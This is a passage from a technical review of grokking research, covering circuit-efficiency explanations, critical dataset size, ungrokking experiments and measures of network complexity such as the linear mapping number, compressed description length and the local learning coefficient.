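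The networks with the temporary penalty reached 50% test accuracy after about 13,500 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for those without it. Both groups had the same η and λ, so 1/(ηλ) was about 9,500 steps for each, and the difference must come from what the networks had learned early. This supports the prediction that a better-aligned NTK shortens the delay. It does not test the theory's other claim, that the error left by weight decay aligns the NTK in ordinary training, because here the penalty aligned it.

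## Dataset-size experiments: when a general rule costs less than memorising

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) derives a critical dataset size by comparing two circuits that both fit the training data. A memorising circuit stores individual answers and needs larger weights with every added example, while a general circuit computes the rule and does not. With enough examples, the general circuit needs smaller weights than the memorising one, and weight decay then shifts the network towards it. The product ηλ sets the pace of many grokking runs, but it does not determine how many training examples a network needs.

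### Cost in weight norm

A network gives each candidate answer a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum, and the cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln(probability of the correct answer). Once the correct answer has the highest logit for every training example, multiplying all the logits by a factor above 1 always lowers this loss. Larger logits usually take larger weights, though, and weight decay penalises those. Training therefore minimises

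L = L_CE + (α/2)|θ|²,

where L_CE is the cross-entropy loss and α the strength of weight decay. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits for a given weight norm.

In the simplest case, a circuit gives the correct answer a logit of w and the other q − 1 answers a logit of zero. Let P be the weight norm that it needs for w = 1. If multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by c^κ, the norm at other values of w is Pw^(1/κ), and the loss becomes

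L = ln[1 + (q − 1)e^(−w)] + (α/2)P²w^(2/κ).

At the minimum the two slopes cancel:

1 − π = (α/κ)P²w^(2/κ − 1),

where π is the probability of the correct answer. A cheaper circuit (a smaller P) settles at larger logits.

Now suppose that a general circuit G and a memorising circuit M give the same logits on the training examples. The cross-entropy loss then depends only on the sum w_G + w_M, so shifting logits from one circuit to the other changes only the weight-decay term. Varma and colleagues prove that for κ ≥ 2 the cheaper circuit ends up with everything. For κ < 2 both survive, in the ratio

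w_G/w_M = (P_M/P_G)^(2κ/(2 − κ)).

The theory predicts that the critical dataset size does not depend on the strength of weight decay, α, as long as some weight decay is present.

The next table uses invented numbers to illustrate the crossing. It assumes that P_G² for the general circuit is always 1,000, while the corresponding value for the memorising circuit equals the number of training examples.

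| Training examples | Memorising cost P_M² | General cost P_G² | General circuit's share of the logits, κ = 1.2 | The same, κ ≥ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 1,000 | 11% | 0 |
| 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 26% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | undecided |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 74% | 100% |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 89% | 100% |

If the memorising circuit gives a confident wrong answer on an unseen pair, the network outputs the right answer only when the general circuit's share exceeds half. Test accuracy would therefore jump at 1,000 examples even for κ = 1.2, where the shares change gradually.

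### The slow general circuit

Weight decay eventually favours the circuit that can produce the same outputs with smaller weights. For generalisation to be delayed, the general circuit must also be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation with two fixed answer tables, one general and one memorising, each with a trainable scale. Each scale was the product of two factors, so each factor grew at a rate proportional to the other. In both circuits, one factor started at zero. The other started at 1 for the memorising circuit and 0.005 for the general one.

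With P_G = 1, P_M = 2 and κ = 1.2, the general circuit became noticeable only after about 2,500 steps. It then largely replaced the memorising circuit, and the test loss fell. When both circuits started with the same factors, the test loss fell together with the training loss. When the general circuit was less efficient than the memorising one (P_G = 4), the test loss never fell.

The simulation shows that these conditions are sufficient for grokking, but Varma and colleagues built in the slow start and list its real cause as an open question. The lazy-to-rich theories offer a possible cause: the general circuit can't form until the network learns new features. *Why Do You Grok?* supports this by proving that a two-layer network's initial features can be enough to fit the training pairs of modular addition.

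Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested the role of speed by timing memorisation and generalisation separately. They trained transformers of many widths on half of the pairs for modular division, and timed memorisation on equally large datasets with random answers. In small networks, generalisation took less time than memorisation and there was no delay, even when the network had ample capacity to store the training set. As the width increased, memorisation sped up more than generalisation did. The smallest network that grokked in all ten runs was typically about 32% smaller than the network for which the two times were equal. Ranking the ten primes tested by either of these network sizes gave almost the same order.

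Curves fitted to these times implied that no width would grok consistently above p ≈ 168. Song and Ye found five cases of consistent grokking at p = 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. Their experiments support the claim that generalisation is delayed only if memorisation is faster. The experiments don't explain the speed of generalisation, which Song and Ye measured in networks that could memorise at the same time.

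### Measuring the two costs

Varma and colleagues measured the efficiency of the memorising and general circuits in one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. To isolate memorisation, they trained networks on random answers. To isolate the general circuit, they trained on large datasets and kept only networks in which more than 95% of the logits' norm came from the cosine pattern of the circular rule. They varied the dataset size, random seed and strength of weight decay.

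At a given logit size, memorising networks needed a larger weight norm when they had more examples to store, while the norm of the general networks did not depend on the number of examples, as the theory requires. But the norms varied a lot between seeds, perhaps because networks with different frequencies need different norms to implement the rule. Varma and colleagues did not use the measured norms to calculate the dataset size at which the two should be equal, so the critical size comes from other experiments.

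### Ungrokking

If memorising is more efficient than the general rule below the critical size, a network that has already learned the rule should lose it when trained further on too few examples. Varma and colleagues named this ungrokking and predicted it before testing it. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training on subsets of seven sizes, from 390 to 1,494 pairs, with ten seeds per size. On small subsets, training accuracy stayed perfect while accuracy on the removed pairs fell from 100% to almost zero. On intermediate subsets, accuracy on the removed pairs fell only partway, to about 70% with 800 to 1,000 examples.

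Ordinary forgetting, in which a network loses an old task while training on a new one, is a poor explanation for these results. Although the removed pairs had been part of the original training set, the networks saw no new examples or answers, and they lost the rule only when the subset was small. The final accuracy also hardly depended on the strength of weight decay, as predicted. In nine further tasks, including other modular operations and permutations, many networks lost the rule in the same way, and the threshold did not depend on weight decay in most of these tasks.

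This is the best evidence for the cost argument, because a theory in which weight decay only affects how fast a network learns doesn't explain why the network would abandon a rule that fits its training data perfectly.

### Semi-grokking

Near the critical size, a network might end with both circuits at similar strength and generalise late to only some of the unseen pairs, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. The theory allows this but does not require it, since one circuit should take over completely when κ ≥ 2. In simple networks without biases, κ is the number of layers, so the formula, read literally, would rule out mixtures in most networks.

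To look for mixtures, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random weights on 1,500 to 2,050 examples. At least six clearly ended in semi-grokking, including one with 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of steps before they generalised fully. With 1,532 examples, one network's test accuracy rose to about 55% after eight million steps, stayed there for ten million more, and then reached 100% as its weight norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suspect that this network had found a more efficient version of the general circuit, and that many of the six would also have generalised fully with more training. Semi-grokking is weaker evidence than ungrokking because a network that has partly generalised may not have finished training.

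### How many examples are critical

Two other groups trained models from random weights on the same task to look for the critical size. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, varied the width of one-layer transformers, with 11 seeds per setting. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, varied only the data for this task. Their estimates of the critical size differ by a factor of about five.

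| Addition modulo 113 | Examples | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Varma and colleagues, starting from a network that knows the rule: about 70% accuracy | 800–1,000 | 6–8% |
| Varma and colleagues, random starting weights: mixed outcomes | 1,500–2,050 | 12–16% |
| Zhu and colleagues, random starting weights: full generalisation | about 2,000 | 16% |
| Huang and colleagues, width 64: nearly full generalisation | about 3,000 | 23% |
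| Huang and colleagues, width 32: nearly full generalisation | about 4,000 | 31% |

The outcome depends on the starting weights as well as on the efficiency of each solution. One network that started from random weights reached about 70% with some 2,000 examples, more than twice as many as in the ungrokking runs. Varma and colleagues call the critical size an oversimplified concept, because the starting weights affect which circuits training finds. For the small subsets, they also confirmed that networks starting with the rule ended at a lower training loss than those starting from random weights, which had evidently not found the lowest-loss solution.

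Estimates of the threshold can also depend on how long the networks are trained. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, place it at 25% of the pairs, after runs of at most 30,000 iterations. The network with 1,532 examples generalised with only 12% of the pairs, but it needed about 18 million steps.

Single runs are also unreliable near the threshold. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with about 12,000 parameters on small arithmetic tasks and counted how many seeds reached 70% test accuracy. Changing only the number of processor threads, which alters rounding errors, reversed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds but left the overall success rate about the same. The critical dataset size is therefore better defined by the share of runs that generalise than by the result of a single run.

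### Two circuits inside one network

The theory treats the circuits as separate parts of the network. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) looked for such parts in networks with 1,000 hidden neurons, trained on sparse parity with three relevant bits out of 40. They removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights until the predictions changed. Before generalisation the predictions depended on a large share of the neurons, but afterwards on only six or eight. The weights of these neurons grew rapidly just before test accuracy rose, while those of most others decayed towards zero. This looks like the shift of weight norm between circuits that Varma and colleagues describe.

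The final circuit was not the smallest possible. Four neurons can compute this parity, but none of the five training runs found a four-neuron solution. Neuron count is not the same as weight norm, but the result is a reason not to assume that training finds the most efficient circuit.

The early, dense circuit may not only memorise individual answers either. In a separate transformer experiment on modular addition, Merrill and colleagues found that test accuracy during the plateau matched the share of test pairs whose reversed pair was in the training set. The network had already learned that order does not matter in addition. Accuracy stayed near zero for division, where order matters.

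To separate neurons that carry the rule from those that memorise, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained two-layer networks on half of the pairs for modular addition and replaced 35% of the training answers with random ones. Without weight decay, the networks learned the rule and also memorised the wrong answers. Neurons with wave-like weights carried the rule. When neurons with irregular weights were removed, the networks reproduced fewer of the wrong answers, but their accuracy on unseen pairs did not fall.

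With suitable weight decay, training accuracy first reached 100% and later fell to about 65%, while test accuracy stayed near 100%. The networks now gave the true answers even where the training set contained wrong ones. Weight decay had removed the memorising neurons although this increased the training error, so the penalty on their weights evidently outweighed the error they prevented. The networks needed weight decay only to remove what they had memorised, not to learn the rule.

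### When the costs change

The critical dataset size is fixed only if the general circuit's cost stays constant as data are added. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied a task where that cost does not stay constant. They trained transformers on basic facts, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and on some of the facts that follow from combining two basic facts. With 7.2 combined facts per basic fact, the network had memorised its training set after 14,000 steps but got at most 9.2% of unseen combinations right. It approached full accuracy on them only after about 50 times as many steps.

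If there are N basic facts and φ combined facts for each, a memorising circuit stores (1 + φ)N facts. The general circuit stores each basic fact at most twice, once for each step of the combination, so it stores at most 2N. Increasing φ raises the relative storage needed for memorising, and networks with a larger φ did generalise sooner. Increasing N at constant φ multiplies both totals by the same factor, and the relative delay stayed the same. Wang and colleagues present this as a correction to the idea of a critical data size, but it agrees well with the underlying argument, which depends on the relative efficiency of the two circuits.

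The number of possible answers also matters. Ootani trained networks to compute ab + cd modulo 8 or 10. With 2,000 of the 10,000 possible inputs, all ten runs generalised for modulus 8 but only four did for modulus 10. With 3,000, all runs generalised for both. Storing one of ten answers takes slightly more information than storing one of eight, which on its own should lower the critical size. The compression argument therefore holds here only if the information needed for the general circuit rises even faster, and nobody has measured that. These small networks also generalised with hardly any delay, so the experiment is evidence about the threshold more than about grokking.

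The effect of network size is less clear. Huang and colleagues found that wider networks needed fewer examples to generalise on modular addition. With 2,600 examples, however, networks of width 24 to 40 only memorised, while narrower and wider ones generalised to some degree. The narrower networks could not store the whole training set, so they had to learn some of the rule to lower their training loss. Huang and colleagues use "ungrokking" for runs that never generalise, so their results do not replicate the experiment in which a network loses a rule it had learned.

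Zhu and colleagues found the opposite trend on film reviews: larger networks needed more data. They had multiplied the initial weights by ten to produce grokking, and this scaling may affect large and small networks differently. The change was also more gradual than on modular addition. That is plausible for language, because no single rule gives all the answers and there may be many circuits of intermediate efficiency. Varma and colleagues say explicitly that the change is sharp only if there are no such circuits.

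Huang and colleagues found that networks needed to be about 1,570 times larger to generalise on addition when 3,000 addition examples were mixed with at least as many subtraction examples that had random answers. This does not follow from the efficiency argument, because the extra examples should not change the relative efficiency of the memorising and generalising circuits for addition. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network first needs enough spare capacity for both tasks.

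### Grokking without weight decay

With weight decay, the norm usually falls, as the theory predicts. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports that the norm at generalisation was typically 42% of its value at memorisation. But networks can grok without weight decay and with a rising norm, and Varma and colleagues consider their explanation's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation.

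Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, give a different reason why weight decay is so often needed. Without it, a network that has memorised its training set keeps lowering the loss by scaling up its logits. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below 2⁻²³ to 1 has no effect. Once the correct logit leads the others by about 16, rounding removes their contribution to the softmax sum. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and the correct answer no longer contributes to the gradient, so learning stops.

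Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits. Networks trained on 40% of the pairs modulo 113 then grokked without weight decay, even though their weight norm rose substantially. With the ordinary softmax, they had stayed at chance. In another experiment, removing the part of each update that only scales up the logits made networks generalise with almost no delay. Much of the plateau may therefore come from updates that mainly make existing answers more confident.

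A rising norm does not by itself refute the efficiency argument. Efficiency is the size of the logits per unit of norm, so it can increase while the norm grows if the logits grow enough. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has a built-in preference similar to that of weight decay, and that the two effects add up. Measuring logits per unit of norm in networks that grok without weight decay would test this.

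The ordinary weight norm may also be the wrong measure for comparing a general rule with memorisation. *Why Do You Grok?* uses the largest single weight, citing evidence that the optimiser Adam, common in grokking experiments, tends to keep it small. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) cites work by Golechha showing that the ordinary norm alone cannot explain grokking. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) measures description length instead.

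Singh and colleagues go further and conclude that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is essential. They first trained a network to grok addition modulo 113, then used its output probabilities as additional targets for a network learning addition modulo 107. With these targets, the new network generalised from 20% of the pairs, with or without weight decay, while its norm rose. Without them, networks failed to generalise from 20% of the pairs, with or without weight decay, and generalised from 30% only with weight decay. The experiment shows that better targets can replace both additional data and weight decay. It is weak evidence against a critical dataset size for ordinary training, because the targets carry information from a network that has already learned addition.

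### Cost or missing information

The embedding theory attributes the threshold to missing information rather than cost. For random pairs at p = 113, the toy model's minimum is very roughly 270 examples. The ungrokking experiments on modular addition all used more than that, yet transformers trained on as many as 390 examples lost the rule.

The toy model is too simple for an exact comparison, but ungrokking distinguishes the two explanations in another way. A network that has learned the rule satisfies every equation that the training pairs impose. Removing pairs removes equations but doesn't create a force that would push the embeddings out of their regular arrangement, whereas a preference for more efficient solutions does.

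For networks trained from random weights, the two explanations are harder to separate. *Why Do You Grok?* proves that two-layer networks that fit the training pairs confidently with small weights generalise from about p^(5/3) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and its experiments agree. The share of the table that suffices therefore falls as p^(−1/3). In Tian's analysis, where the data must preserve the useful features, it falls as (log p)/p. Raising p from 113 to 1,130 would reduce the share by a factor of about 2.2 under the first result and 6.7 under the second. Tian's experiments fit the faster decline, while Bi and colleagues saw a roughly constant threshold in transformers. The three studies used different networks and training procedures, so the disagreement does not yet favour either explanation.

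## Measurements of network complexity during training

Some networks grok while their weight norm rises, so the norm is at best a rough measure of how complicated their solutions are. A linear network, for example, computes a single linear map regardless of its number of layers, but its norm can take almost any value. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, use this example to argue for a measure that depends on what the network computes. If grokking is compression, such a measure should fall during the plateau, while accuracy on unseen examples is still poor.

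### Counting linear maps

A network with ReLU activations divides the space of inputs into regions and applies one linear map in each. The number of regions is an older measure of complexity, but a network with smooth activations has no sharp regions to count. The linear mapping number (LMN) extends the idea to any network. It estimates how many different linear maps it would take to reproduce the network on a given dataset. The calculation has five steps:

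1. Take two inputs and feed the network 21 evenly spaced points on the straight line between them.
2. Follow each output along this path and calculate r², the squared correlation between the output and the position on the path. It is 1 if the output changes along a straight line and 0 if it follows a symmetric parabola. The average of r² over all outputs is the linear connectivity of the two inputs.
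3. Enter the connectivities of all N inputs in an N × N matrix, with ones on the diagonal.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the matrix, drop any minus signs and divide by the total. This gives N numbers qᵢ that add up to 1.
5. Treat these numbers as probabilities and compute their entropy in bits, S = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ. The LMN is 2^S.

Suppose six inputs form three pairs, with a perfectly straight path within each pair and a connectivity of zero between pairs. The matrix then has three 2 × 2 blocks of ones and zeros everywhere else. Each block has the eigenvalues 2 and 0, so three of the qᵢ are 1/3 and the others are 0. The entropy is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and the LMN is 3. More generally, c such clusters of equal size give an LMN of c, and clusters of unequal size give a lower value. For example, if four of the six inputs belong together and the other two stand alone, the LMN is about 2.4.

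For real networks, the LMN is a graded measure rather than an exact count of linear regions. If the output stays flat for the first half of the path between two inputs and then rises steadily, r² is 0.8, even though the inputs are in different linear regions.

Liu and colleagues trained small three-layer networks on 80% of the examples for addition modulo 31, composition of permutations of four objects, and XOR on five-digit binary numbers. (XOR compares two numbers digit by digit and outputs 1 where they differ.) They measured the LMN from the first hidden layer to the output, so the straight paths ran between two sets of hidden values.

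On all three tasks, the LMN fell steadily between memorisation and generalisation, and its relation to the test loss was close to linear, while the weight norm's was curved and more complicated. On addition, the network had memorised its training pairs by step 200 and generalised by step 7,600. The LMN then levelled off, as it did for permutations. Paths between inputs were also fairly straight before training, because an untrained network is close to linear. A low LMN therefore suggests that a network has learned a general rule only if it already fits its training data.

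On XOR, the LMN fell to about 15, rose to about 20 after generalisation and then fell again. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network was moving between two general solutions. It could treat the four possible pairs of digits at each of the five positions separately, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 cases, or treat (0, 1) and (1, 0) alike, which makes 5 × 3 = 15. These counts match the measured values, but Liu and colleagues did not look for the cases inside the network. It is also unclear why the LMN should equal the total number of cases. Five positions with three cases each allow 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and each could in principle need its own linear map.

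The result also depends on which layer is measured. In the addition network, only the first hidden layer showed the slow decline in LMN. The LMN of the embedding layer and the second hidden layer levelled off soon after memorisation. Liu and colleagues explain that the embeddings are too far from the output and the second hidden layer is too close to it. This explanation is reasonable, but anyone applying the LMN to a new architecture would first have to find the informative layer.

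### The size of a compressed network

A compressed file of a network's weights, together with the program that unpacks it, fully describes the network, so their combined size is an upper bound on the network's Kolmogorov complexity. The bound is nearly useless for raw weights, because most of the file is incompressible noise from the random initial weights and from training. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues found that the compressed size of the raw weights barely changed during training, even in networks that grokked.

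They therefore remove the noise first. Their criterion comes from rate–distortion theory, which studies how few bits a message needs when a limited amount of error is acceptable. For a network with weights θ, they look for simplified weights θ̂ that have nearly the same training loss:

|L(θ̂) − L(θ)| < ε.

DeMoss and colleagues simplify the network by rounding every weight to the nearest multiple of a fixed width and by reducing the rank of the weight matrices. Any matrix is a sum of terms, each a column multiplied by a row and scaled by a number called the singular value. Dropping the terms with small singular values reduces the rank and can save a lot of space. A 128 × 512 matrix has 65,536 entries, but a sum of ten terms takes only 10 × (128 + 512) = 6,400 numbers. An automatic search tries many rounding widths and ranks, compresses every acceptable version with the standard program bzip2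 and keeps the smallest file. The resulting bounds were 30 to 40 times tighter than those from raw weights.

The main experiments use a loose tolerance of ε = 1. If the original network has almost no training loss, the simplified one may give the correct answers a typical probability of only e⁻¹, or 37%. The measure therefore describes a coarse approximation of the network. Smaller tolerances gave larger files, but the curves over training kept the same shape.

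The networks were transformers with one or two layers that learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113 from 20 or 30% of the pairs. Their compressed size changed as the compression theory requires. In networks with regularisation, it rose during memorisation, peaked around the time the network had memorised its training set, and fell as test accuracy rose. Networks without regularisation never generalised, and their compressed size usually stayed high.

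DeMoss and colleagues also designed a regulariser to make networks more compressible. A weight can store about log(range/precision) bits. Weight decay limits the range, but the network can still store information in the fine digits. The regulariser therefore adds random noise to the weights whenever the network computes an output, which makes those digits useless. It also penalises the spectral entropy of each weight matrix, which is the entropy of its singular values after division by their sum. The exponential of this entropy is the matrix's effective rank. A matrix with ten equal singular values and no others has an effective rank of 10, while a matrix dominated by one singular value has an effective rank close to 1.

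Networks trained with these two measures plus weight decay grokked and ended up smaller than networks with weight decay alone. This shows that the regulariser works, but it is weak evidence that compression causes generalisation, because weight decay was enough for grokking by itself. The penalty also targets the same low-rank structure that the compression method exploits, so it directly caused part of the decline in these networks' measured complexity.

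An upper bound on complexity can also fall because the weights come to suit the compressor better. When DeMoss and colleagues compressed by rounding alone, the rise and fall in measured complexity disappeared for networks trained with ordinary weight decay on addition and subtraction. In these networks, the pattern appeared only with a compression method that exploits low rank.

The theory guarantees less about generalisation than the curves suggest. The relevant theorem limits the test error to the training error plus about √(K/2n), where K is the complexity in bits and n is the number of training examples. With 20% of the pairs at p = 113, n is 2,554, so the added term is below 1 only if the network compresses to less than about 5,100 bits, or 640 bytes. None of the networks compressed that far, so the theorem guarantees nothing about their test error, even for those that answered every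 test pair correctly.

### A network with 48 layers

In *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same decline in a much larger network, a 48-layer transformer modelled on GPT-2. They divided the weights of each layer by value into four groups of equal size and cut the resulting grid of group labels into 4 × 4 blocks. Their measure adds up the complexity of each distinct block, which is higher the more rarely short random programs produce that block, and the logarithm of the number of copies. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor leaves the measure unchanged, because the groups depend only on the order of the weights.

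The measure stayed high until about step 1,000, while the network was memorising. It fell steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when test accuracy rose. By step 100,000 it had reached its minimum, and the weights formed visible bands. Zhang and colleagues also copied the activity of individual attention heads from one input to another to see which heads affected the answer. During memorisation, influential heads were scattered across all layers. By the end of training they were concentrated in roughly the first and last 16 layers, and skipping the attention heads in the middle layers hardly changed accuracy.

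These results extend the compression pattern to a network as large as some used for language, but the task was still arithmetic modulo 97. A network with well over a billion weights has far more than it needs to learn such a table, so unsurprisingly it can do without a third of its layers. Text has no single rule that could replace everything the network has stored, and the experiment does not show how complexity would change in a network trained on text.

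### Separating the rule from the memorised answers

General measures of complexity cannot show what a network is discarding. Nanda and colleagues could identify this for modular addition because they knew which five frequencies their trained transformer used for the circular rule. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly while accuracy appears stuck. To compute the restricted loss, they keep only the five frequencies in the network's outputs, which shows how well the rule performs on its own. To compute the excluded loss, they remove only those frequencies, which shows how well the network performs without the rule.

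Both losses changed continuously before test accuracy rose. Nanda and colleagues call the gradual construction of the rule "circuit formation" and the later removal of the memorised answers "cleanup". During circuit formation the network contains both the memorised answers and the developing rule, so its total complexity need not fall. The large drop in complexity should come with cleanup, at about the same time as the jump in accuracy. This timing agrees with the description-length curves.

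The cleanup can be incomplete when accuracy reaches its maximum. In the final network, the map from the last hidden layer to the outputs was very nearly rank 10, with one cosine and one sine for each of five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the outputs with a pure sum of the five cosine waves, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The removed part was therefore still raising the loss slightly, long after it had stopped affecting the answers.

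Progress measures of this kind are more informative than the LMN or a file size, but researchers must first train the network and understand how it works. The frequencies a network uses vary between runs, so researchers can calculate the restricted loss for early steps only after the run ends.

### How much room the good weights take up

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many different weight settings compute the same function. It measures complexity by how precisely the weights have to be set. Start from trained weights and consider all nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly as

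V(ε) ∝ ε^ℓ,

up to a slowly varying logarithmic factor. The exponent ℓ is the local learning coefficient. If d weights each raise the loss quadratically, the set is a ball of radius √ε in d dimensions and ℓ = d/2. Weights that do not affect the loss add nothing. The value 2ℓ is therefore an effective number of parameters, and a small coefficient means that the network works without careful tuning.

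The theory also gives a reason to expect simple solutions. In Bayesian learning from n examples, a solution with training loss L is more probable if it has a lower free energy, which is approximately nL + ℓ ln n. If two solutions fit equally well and their coefficients ℓ differ by 2, the simpler one is favoured by a factor of n², or a million for 1,000 examples. This preference depends on the number of examples, which stays fixed during grokking, so the theory can rank the solutions but does not predict how many steps training takes to get from one to the other.

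Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, accept this limit and use the coefficient only to compare the memorising and general solutions. They derive formulas for two-layer networks that square their hidden values. With K hidden units and a modulus of p, the coefficient is at most pK/2 for the memorising solution and equals K(3p − 1)/2 for a typical general solution.

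Taken at face value, these formulas contradict the argument, because they imply that the theory would favour memorisation. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the coefficient is at most about 27,000 for the memorising solution and about 81,000 for the general solution. The two values are not fully comparable, because the first formula treats the hidden weights as frozen and counts only the output weights. Cullen and colleagues also describe the second formula as a reference value, and particular solutions can have smaller coefficients. By the same formulas, the general solution could have the smaller coefficient only if fewer than about a third of the hidden units were effectively distinct.

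The measurements support the argument better than the formulas do. Researchers estimate the coefficient by moving the weights randomly around their trained values and recording how much the loss rises. Cullen and colleagues did this for 100 networks at p = 53, using only the training data. The coefficient peaked after memorisation, fell while test accuracy climbed, and kept falling for some time after accuracy had reached its maximum. But its final value grew in proportion to network width, even though networks of every width generalised, so it depends on how a network implements the rule as well as on how simple the rule is.

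If lower free energy drives grokking, the size of the drop might predict how long the network takes to grok. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested this on 500 small networks learning addition modulo 53, of which 168 grokked. The time from memorisation to generalisation was related to the change in free energy in the expected direction, but the relation explained little of the variation between runs. A second test, on small networks that pass through several abrupt changes, was inconclusive because the trend reversed when Lakkapragada used a different method to detect the changes.

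The hypothesis is modelled on chemistry, where the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy barrier. But a barrier depends on the energy peak between two states, while the drop in free energy is only the difference between the states themselves. A poor correlation is therefore not very surprising, and Lakkapragada names a method for estimating barriers as the next step.

The same paper checks its estimates against linear networks of limited rank, for which theory gives the exact coefficient. The estimates had the right shape but were about 13% too low. On a curve-fitting task, a wide network that memorised had a smaller coefficient than a simple model that generalised. The coefficient may therefore be more reliable for following one network through training than for comparing architectures.

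For transformers on modular arithmetic, the evidence from singular learning theory is weaker than the frequent use of its vocabulary suggests. Zhang and colleagues calculated a substitute for the coefficient in a separate model instead of measuring the coefficient of their 48-layer network. The substitute dropped from about p²/2 to p/2, but this follows from the model's design, which includes an explicit penalty on the number of non-zero weights. They present the drop as a hypothesis about transformers.

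### Forgetting the inputs

De Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *Two-phase perspective on deep learning dynamics*, propose that all deep learning consists of fast curve fitting followed by slow compression. They measure the mutual information between the inputs and a hidden layer, which is the number of bits of information about the input that the layer's values contain. They trained two-layer transformers on division modulo 96 and on permutations of five objects, for a million steps without weight decay.

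On division, the mutual information rose until about step 5,000, when the training error had vanished, and then declined until the network generalised at about step 100,000. On permutations, it peaked at about step 100,000, and the network finished generalising hundreds of thousands of steps later. The peak came at about the same time in both layers of the transformer. When de Mello Koch and Ghosh added weight decay, everything happened earlier, but the peak still coincided with the end of fitting.

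These networks compressed and generalised without weight decay, whereas those of DeMoss and colleagues, also trained without it, did neither. The results need not conflict, because the tasks, network sizes and training fractions differ, but they show that networks can sometimes compress without a regulariser.

The mutual information is harder to interpret than its name suggests. To calculate it, de Mello Koch and Ghosh sort the values of each hidden neuron into bins. A trained network always gives the same input the same hidden values, so the input determines the bin and the mutual information equals the entropy of the bins. This is 3 bits if a neuron's values spread evenly over eight bins, and 1 bit if they spread evenly over two. A decline means that the values have clustered. This may happen because the network has discarded details of the input, but the measurement also depends on the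 choice of bins. Liu and colleagues likewise warn that earlier claims about a compression phase were sensitive to technical details.

De Mello Koch and Ghosh compare the second phase with renormalisation, a method physicists use to describe a material at larger and larger scales. In a simple version, physicists repeatedly replace each small block of neighbouring atoms with its average. Most of the original parameters shrink towards zero, while a few grow and determine the behaviour at large scales. In the network, the linear regions would correspond to the fine detail. Two regions can become one, for example, when the boundary between them moves outside the range of the inputs or merges with another boundary. The comparison fits the falling LMN, but de Mello Koch and Ghosh offer it as a possibility and did not test it.

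In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) carried out a renormalisation step on trained networks. The main obstacle is that hidden neurons have no positions, and so no neighbours to merge. Chen and colleagues calculated how strongly each pair of neurons interacts in the training loss and arranged all 500 neurons in a line, with strongly interacting ones close together. The nearest pairs interacted 2.1 times as strongly as the most distant ones. The team then merged neighbouring neurons into 250 blocks and compared the interactions before and after merging, in networks at 65 combinations of training time and weight decay.

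This comparison gives exponents that describe how various quantities change near the transition, and direct measurements agreed with them to within 1 to 10%. The derivation calls for caution for two reasons. First, the interaction is only twice as strong for neighbours as for distant neurons, so they are neighbours only in a very weak sense. Second, the exponents come from a fitted 2 × 2 matrix with eigenvalues 1.57 and −1.62. Merging in pairs should give an eigenvalue of 2^y for an exponent y. The first eigenvalue gives y ≈ 0.65, but 2^y is never negative for real y, so the second exponent can be obtained only by dropping the minus sign.

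Chen and colleagues merged neurons in snapshots of networks, whereas De Mello Koch and Ghosh suggest that training itself does something similar over time. Even perfect agreement between the exponents would not test that suggestion.

### Whether compression comes first

Compression can explain generalisation only if it does not come afterwards, and the measures give different timings. The LMN falls well before test accuracy reaches its maximum, but roughly in line with the test loss, so it does not precede every sign of generalisation. Its early fall mainly shows that accuracy responds late to an improvement already under way. The description length falls as accuracy rises, while the effective rank of the embeddings can fall long after accuracy has risen.

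*At-Grok Is Not Converged*, an audit from July 2026, tracked the effective rank for 200,000 steps in networks with one hidden layer that learned addition or multiplication modulo 59. The weight norm stayed fixed throughout each run, at a level that varied between runs. In the networks that generalised fastest on addition, the effective rank fell from about 50 when test accuracy reached 90% to about 7 at the end. The median delay between reaching 90% accuracy and coming close to the final rank was 18,000 steps for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as generalisation had taken. The median depends on the tolerance used to define "close", but it was above 10,000 steps for every tolerance in the audit.

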